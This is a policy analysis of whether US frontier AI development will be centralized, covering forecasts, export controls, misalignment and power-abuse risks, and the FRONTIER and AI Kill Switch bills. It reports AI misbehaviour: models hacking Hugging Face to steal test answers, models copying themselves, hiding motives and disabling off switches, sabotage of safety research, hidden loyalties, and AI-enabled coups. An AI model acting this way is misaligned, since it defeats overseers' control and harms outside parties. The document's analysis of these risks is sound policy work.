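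People also argue that a government alarmed about national security will insist on a single project. Forethought replies that governments can get involved through contracts and partnerships instead. This seems the strongest of the three replies, because it describes what has happened since. Hadshar and Davidson prefer several projects mainly because of the danger of concentrated power, which is a separate matter from how likely a single project is.

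### What forecasters expect

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) is the most careful survey, based on a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. Participants estimated who would build the first AI system that makes leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster, assuming this happens in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model to use as it liked.

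On average, participants gave a government-led project a 34% chance. They also estimated the chances of different routes, which correspond roughly to the forms of centralization:

| Who builds the system | Probability | Closest form |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more labs in a government-led consortium | 14% | Single national project |
| One private lab under a voluntary contract | 9% | Favoured lab |
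| A government lab from start to finish | 4% | Government-run lab |
| A private lab whose project moves to a government lab midway | 4% | Government-run lab |
| One private lab under legal compulsion | 3% | Favoured lab, perhaps an unwilling one |
| No government-led project | 66% | Supervised labs, or very little control |

The 66% includes outcomes as different as no government control and a system in which officials can delay every launch but don't direct training. The survey is therefore good evidence against a single national project as the default, but it does not show how strictly the government will supervise private labs.

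Participants thought a consortium was the most likely kind of government project, mainly because officials would not want to pick a winner. Four of them argued that any government project was unlikely because Washington moves slowly and the system might arrive within a few years. That argument has become stronger. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic warned in June 2026 that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help.

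Historical precedent suggested a higher chance of a government-led project. The workshop's organizers collected 35 American innovations and found that the government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of past AI developments. Weighting their five categories equally gave a 59% chance that the government would lead. Participants raised their estimates only slightly after seeing these figures. Their average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%, so their 34% estimate is rough at best. They gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government led it.

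Metaculus users have forecast broader questions. By late 2025, 82 people had answered *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), with a combined forecast of 20% for a takeover of any company or project before 2029. On an earlier question, about whether the group that develops the first AGI would belong to a nationalized organization, the forecast was 12% in December 2024.

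Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, have given higher figures. In September 2025, Manifold's market *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* showed a 78% chance of "soft nationalization" at one or more frontier companies by 2030, and a 47% chance of "hard nationalization". To count as soft, the government's measures had to fall into at least two of three groups: management, operations and finance. The June 2026 requirement that Anthropic have a license for every foreign user arguably counted as an operations measure, but nothing public suggests that the government imposed measures on it from either of the other groups.

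Traders gave hard nationalization a 21% chance at OpenAI, 25% at Anthropic, 19% at Google DeepMind, 30% at xAI and 39% at some other frontier company. If these events were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 80%. The market put that chance at 47%, much closer to 39%, the lowest figure consistent with those prices. Traders seem to think the government would take over several labs together or none at all. That would fit a single national project better than a favoured lab, although prices in a small play-money market are often inconsistent.

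A separate Manifold question, on whether a top American lab will be nationalized by 2030, stood at 42% in January 2025. By June 2026 it had risen to 65%, with only 39 participants, according to CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?*, a page that tracks such markets. A rise is believable after the events of that spring, but 65% looks too high, because the president says he won't nationalize a lab and officials have so far not needed to.

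### Why an international project is harder to reach

Export controls and clearances make an international project less likely, because they give American agencies a veto over foreign participation, even if a treaty promises it. Suppose the United States, Britain and Japan set up a joint lab in California. If model weights are controlled technology, giving a Japanese researcher access to them is a deemed export, and the Commerce Department can require a license. If the work is classified, she also needs a clearance, which normally requires US citizenship. Moving the lab to London would not avoid export controls, since sending the weights there is an ordinary export.

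Google DeepMind is based in London, so even in a purely American project, a rule that limited the work to cleared US citizens would shut out many of its researchers.

The June export order cut off allies' citizens along with everyone else's. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the loss of access for Anthropic's own foreign employees perhaps the most worrying part. Britain reportedly asked for an exemption for its people and companies, and Washington refused. An ally that has seen this is more likely to spend money on its own data centers, which leaves less for a joint project. *AI 2027* has a similar episode, in which the US government leaves Britain uninformed and later offers its closest intelligence allies only limited access.

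Officials can get around these obstacles by granting exceptions. Commerce's letter of June 26 let the foreign employees of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and the department could do the same for researchers from allied countries. Aschenbrenner points to the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb despite extreme secrecy. But if Washington could withdraw the exceptions, the project would still be American, with foreign participants. An international project would require the United States to share control over decisions with other governments, and in 2026 it was taking that control for itself.

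In a 2026 note, Forethought tentatively concluded that an international AGI project is both feasible and desirable, and included a draft treaty. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested a more modest US-led body for AI governance, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly including China. Such a body could inspect national labs without building models itself, so it would be compatible with supervised labs and much easier to agree on.

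### What would change the default

**One lab pulls far ahead.** This would most likely produce a favoured lab. Suppose the leader builds an AI that makes its research ten times faster, and its rival needs some months at the normal pace to build the same thing. In the meantime the leader's advantage grows:

| Time the rival needs to catch up to that point | The leader's further progress, measured at the old pace |
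|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months |
| 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 9 months | 7.5 years |

The real gap would be smaller if a shortage of chips slowed the leader's experiments. But even a rival only one month behind could end up far behind, so today's close race is weaker protection against one lab dominating than it looks. Officials would then have to decide whether to protect the leader, make it share its technology, or move more chips to it. If they distrusted the leader, they might use the same powers to help a rival instead.

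If a foreign government stole model weights, the first response would more likely be stricter supervision than a national project. Every lab would have clearances and government security staff. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expected the discovery of Chinese infiltration to help start a national project. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government could not protect several projects, and note that a single project might attract more serious attacks. A single national project becomes likely if the thefts continue and officials decide they can secure only one or two sites.

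**War breaks out.** A war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could make chips scarce just as the military wanted more of them. The president would then have a much better case for an allocation order. Officials could pool the labs' compute in a single national project, much like the government ran competing railroads as one system in 1918. If they thought that would take too long, they might give the chips to whichever lab could use them fastest. Five of the 11 workshop participants said that a military rival's advances would make legal compulsion more likely.

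If a lab runs out of money, the result depends on who rescues it. If a large technology company buys the lab, there will be one fewer developer, but the others will remain under supervision. A federal rescue would make it a favoured lab, at least until its competitors asked for the same help. Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them, but they also suggest returning OpenAI to its nonprofit roots or turning both companies into university research centers. A takeover would create a government-run lab. The other two options would probably leave the labs unable to pay for frontier training without large public grants.

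**A new administration takes office.** A president who wanted less control could drop the review framework and stop threatening labs with export orders, though the legal powers would remain. A president from the left might seek public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, urges the American left to expropriate the AI companies, which he sees as embedding themselves in the security state. The Cairo Review reports that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, also mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence.

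Public ownership would leave the labs separate at first. Under Senator Sanders's plan, the government could gain a blocking vote at each large lab while they continued to compete. But a government with large stakes in three labs would bear part of the cost whenever all three paid for similar training runs. If each run cost $10 billion, combining them could save up to $20 billion. Over time, the potential savings would give the government a financial reason to merge several supervised labs into a single national project, even if no one had planned to.

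## Effects on misalignment risk and on abuse of power

People who want to centralize AI development often cite safety. They worry most about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Opponents worry more about what a president or a chief executive could do with AI that obeys them. Forethought leans towards several projects because it fears concentrated power, but still finds it very unclear whether one project or several would be better overall. Supervised labs, the default so far, need a separate assessment because they give the government only some of the powers that a single project would.

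### Four claimed safety gains

Supporters say centralization would reduce racing between labs, leave more time for safety work, better protect model weights, and let someone stop a dangerous release.

Government supervision can reduce racing if one rule binds every lab. Labs race because a lab that waits can lose sales to one that doesn't. Suppose two labs finish equally good models on the same day, and launching a month before the other is worth $1 billion. If one lab spends that month on extra safety tests, the other collects the $1 billion. If officials hold both models for the month, either lab can run the tests without giving the other a head start. But in June 2026 officials restricted Anthropic and OpenAI separately, without a published standard. For about a week in July, Fable 5 was on sale while GPT-5.6 was still waiting for clearance.

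Even a common rule would only slow launches, because both labs could train their next models while they waited. A single project would go further by removing the domestic rival, but Forethought points out that teams inside it could still race each other. The project would also still be racing China. Competition has some safety benefits too, since it gives labs a reason to look for faults in each other's systems. Amazon, which builds its own models, reported the way around Fable 5's safeguards, although it is also Anthropic's supplier.

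The case for a single project is stronger when it comes to time for safety work. Suppose the top American labs are one month apart and the best Chinese lab is eight months behind. The leading lab, acting alone, could pause for about a month before a rival passed it, but a merged American project could pause for up to eight. This would help only if the project's leaders used their lead for safety work, and they might prefer to keep it. Supervised labs could get the same time from a common pause on training, but the government has shown no sign of ordering one. The current 30-day review adds little time, because a lab can run its own tests during the review.

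The government can help several labs guard their model weights without merging them, though at a higher total cost. A merged project would have fewer sites to guard, but not necessarily fewer people who could leak the weights, especially if the government expanded it to beat China. As long as the security partnerships remain voluntary, supervision protects weights less well because a lab can decline the help.

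The government can stop a release, but it may not pick the right one. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes weaknesses in all three agencies responsible for the classified tests. The administration cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA avoided steep cuts but lost its leaders in a political purge. The Treasury knows banking security but lacks broader expertise in AI risks. It is also unclear what happens if the 30 days run out before the agencies finish testing, or if they and the lab disagree about how serious a fault is.

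### Training and internal use

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test of their hacking skills and broke in to get the answer sheets, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that this happened during internal testing, so a government veto over release would not have prevented it.

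Much of the risk from misalignment arises before a launch:

| Stage | What a misaligned model might do | Who decides now | What would give the government a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Learn an unintended goal and hide it from testers | The lab | A permit for large training runs |
| Internal use | Sabotage safety research, copy its own weights or attack outside computers | The lab | Inspectors inside the lab, or an order restricting internal use |
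| Release | Cause harm through millions of customers' accounts | The lab on paper, though officials can delay a launch | Review before release, or an export order |

A release veto could even increase the risk from internal use. If officials hold back a model for 60 days, the lab's staff can keep using it to design the next model, while outside researchers who might have noticed odd behavior have no access. The June order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees but did not forbid its American staff to use the models.

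The veto works better against misuse by customers than against misalignment. The June standoff ended after Anthropic trained a classifier to block dangerous requests, but a classifier like this does little about a model that has dangerous goals of its own.

Mark and Scher describe a system that would start earlier, called "approval regulation", in which a developer could need permission to train a model, to release its weights and to sell access to it. Precedents include drug regulation, where officials follow a product through several stages before it goes on sale, and nuclear power, where a company needs permission both to build a reactor and to run it. Mark and Scher want rules in place early because governments usually act after a disaster, and people might not recover from one caused by AI that is smarter than they are. They concede that rulemaking may be too slow to keep up with AI.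 Power over training would also give officials much more influence over each lab, which would make abuse easier.

A single project would put all three stages under government control. Whether that is safer depends partly on how independent the labs' mistakes are. Suppose each of three labs has a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous model. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one lab does is about 14%, so a single project with a 10% chance would be safer. But if the labs use the same methods and would all fail together, their combined risk is only 5%, and the same project would be twice as dangerous.

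The example also leaves out what happens after a failure. If one of several labs built a dangerous system, the other labs' models and researchers could help detect and contain it, whereas nobody outside a single project would have comparable tools.

### How officials could abuse control over models

Because the review framework is unpublished, outsiders would struggle to prove that officials had broken its rules. The Center for American Progress gives two examples of how officials could favor allies. They could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to the newest models before an election, and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The president could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one his family had invested in, launch its own.

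Both examples are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the June action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But there is some evidence that people outside the formal process can influence it. The Brennan Center cites reports that David Sacks, after leaving his White House post, helped persuade Trump to delay the June executive order. Sacks dropped his opposition once officials shortened the review period. Some AI developers have also made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation, though none of this proves that anyone bought a favorable decision.

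Officials could also punish critics. Anthropic's blacklisting is the best-documented possible case, though the two courts disagreed about whether it was retaliation.

Governments could use their control over releases to control what models tell people. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, imagines officials first asking a lab to show that its model won't help build a cyberweapon before they approve it. A later administration might ask the lab to explain why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel says China's political tests for AI models grew out of a light registration requirement in much this way. The Center for American Progress thinks the Trump administration could make such demands secretly, and points to the administration's executive order against "woke AI". A secret demand would be hard to detect, because labs often change their models' answers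 for ordinary reasons.

The most extreme danger is that a small group uses AI to seize power. Forethought's 2025 paper *AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that anyone attempting a coup has needed help from soldiers, police and civil servants, who can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would weaken that check. The paper describes three dangers:

- Leaders replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them instead of to the law.
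- A developer trains a hidden loyalty into a model, and testers miss it.
- A small group gets exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else has.

The Pentagon's use of AI bears on the first danger because the any-lawful-use clauses in its contracts give labs little say over what the military does with their models. Pre-release review bears on the third danger, but 30 days of early access to a slightly better model would hardly be enough for a coup. A single project that kept its best models from the public could gain a much larger advantage.

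In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that a human coup would also make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. If so, a policy that reduces misalignment by concentrating power could undo some of its own benefit.

Spreading the same abilities widely is also risky. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that hacking abilities like Mythos's will reach other labs and eventually open models. A small group could then disrupt important systems at a critical moment without first controlling a government. Restricting access to trusted partners delays this, but gives those partners an advantage over everyone else.

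### Labs and the state as checks on each other

Rival labs are a weak check on how the state uses AI, because a government that can choose among several suppliers needs only one to agree. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced a deal within hours.

Rival labs are more useful for exposing manipulation. If officials pressured one lab to slant its model's answers, users could compare them with another lab's. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that competing models and diverse sources of knowledge protect the public against concentrated power. That protection weakens if officials pressure every lab at once, though secret pressure is more likely to leak when several companies know about it.

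The state, in turn, can check the labs. A chief executive who wanted a model secretly loyal to them would have to get it past testers who don't work for the company. If the government ran a single project instead, it would be inspecting its own work. The Atomic Energy Commission had this problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974.

| Threat | Several supervised labs | Single national project |
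|---|---|---|
| A president wants models to favor one party | Users can compare the labs' answers, unless every lab complies | Users can compare only with older or foreign models |
| Executives train a hidden loyalty into a model | Government testers and rival researchers can look for it | The project's own staff and overseers have to find it |
| The military wants to use AI unlawfully | One lab can refuse, but another may agree | Employees can refuse, but no independent company can |

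Courts and Congress could still intervene in both cases, but intervening in a single project would be harder if most of its work were secret.

### The argument over full nationalization

Some on the left think supervision leaves too much power with the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that private owners should not control. He notes that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. He considers the executives untrustworthy and complains that the public cannot see whether the labs are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud. In a longer introduction three days later, he adds that the owners should get nothing for their companies. He calls this a "sovereignty question" and suggests using the Defense Production Act.

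Ackerman makes a good case that outsiders need to see inside the labs. His legal plan is much weaker, because the defense law he would use no longer allows requisition and the Constitution requires compensation. Seizure would also give a president direct control of the companies. Ackerman objects to AI becoming embedded in the security state, but a takeover under that law could embed it further.

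Ackerman's criticism of Anthropic's draft bill also seems unfair. The bill would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold for emergency powers doesn't make smaller harms legal, but Ackerman reads it as permission to harm up to 50 people.

Others make a milder case for public ownership. Schneier and Sanders point out that founders who distrusted corporate AI development started both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that market incentives then co-opted the companies. They want public models aligned to democratic values instead of profits. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that any taxpayer bailout should come with public ownership. Removing the profit motive would reduce one cause of racing, but governments race too, as the United States did to build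 the hydrogen bomb. Someone would also have to decide which values count as democratic, and a president would want to influence that decision.

Opponents of nationalization fear that kind of influence most. Thierer quotes Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech group, warning that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". Sacks has also warned against nationalization, and he called Senator Sanders's plan for government equity a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

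Thierer would rely on broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. Loesel would have labs voluntarily give CAISI access to models with important new abilities a few weeks before release. Voluntary testing has the advantage of giving officials information without giving them leverage. But it would not let anyone outside a lab stop dangerous training or internal use, which is a serious gap if Hubinger's estimate is even roughly right.

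Neither side gives a convincing reason to combine inspection with ownership. The Brennan Center suggests that Congress could create an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Such a body could address much of Ackerman's complaint about secrecy without giving the president control of the companies.

### Proposed legal safeguards

Two bipartisan House bills from July 2026 would put emergency powers over AI into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

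| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA's director |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| What the order can restrict | Development, deployment and internal use | Operation of the model and users' access to it |
| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | None |
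| Appeal | A hearing at Commerce, then a federal court in Washington | A petition to the department within 48 hours, and review by the D.C. Circuit |
| Role of Congress | Receives each order within three days | Receives a report on each order |

The FRONTIER Act would do more about misalignment because it covers training and internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The bill uses roughly the same casualty and damage thresholds as Anthropic's draft. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so the bill would do little to restrain the government's own use of AI.

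The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise this number but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

The bill would limit the government more strictly than anything that applied in June. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under the bill, and a lab could sue over any other restriction imposed on those grounds. But officials could cite different grounds. The June letter relied partly on the danger from foreign military intelligence, and a court might have to decide whether that was the real reason.

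A lab also could not challenge a provisional order in court until Commerce had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. It could ask for a hearing at the department, where the secretary would have up to 30 days to decide. If a model earned $50 million a day, as in the earlier hypothetical, the lab could lose $1.5 billion in that time. The June controls lasted only 18 days, so a similar order under the bill could end before a court considered whether the evidence supported it.

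The time limits would help more. Commerce could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and it would need a new written finding to renew a final order. The department would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. It would also have to apply any risk-assessment methods it had published, but the emergency section doesn't require it to publish any, so labs might still not know the standard in advance.

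Neither bill includes the congressional override that the Center for American Progress has suggested. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without giving the president a chance to veto the cancellation. A president could therefore veto an override, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to cancel the order. An order that expired unless Congress voted to extend it would be a stronger safeguard, but Congress might fail to act in a real emergency.

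The AI Kill Switch Act has larger gaps. It covers companies that offer their AI to others and excludes incidents during "structured testing", so it might not apply to the attack that preceded the bill. Its supporters could answer that the test was no longer contained once the models broke into another company. The bill also relies on CISA, which lost a third of its staff. Even a well-staffed agency could not be sure that a shutdown order would work, because models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch, according to Semafor.

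A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would replace an informal threat with a legal duty, but it would make release depend more on the government.

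None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It is part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), which had drawn opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which would remove another check on both the labs and the federal government.

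In September, Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced a new effort to get House leaders to act (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). A day later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.
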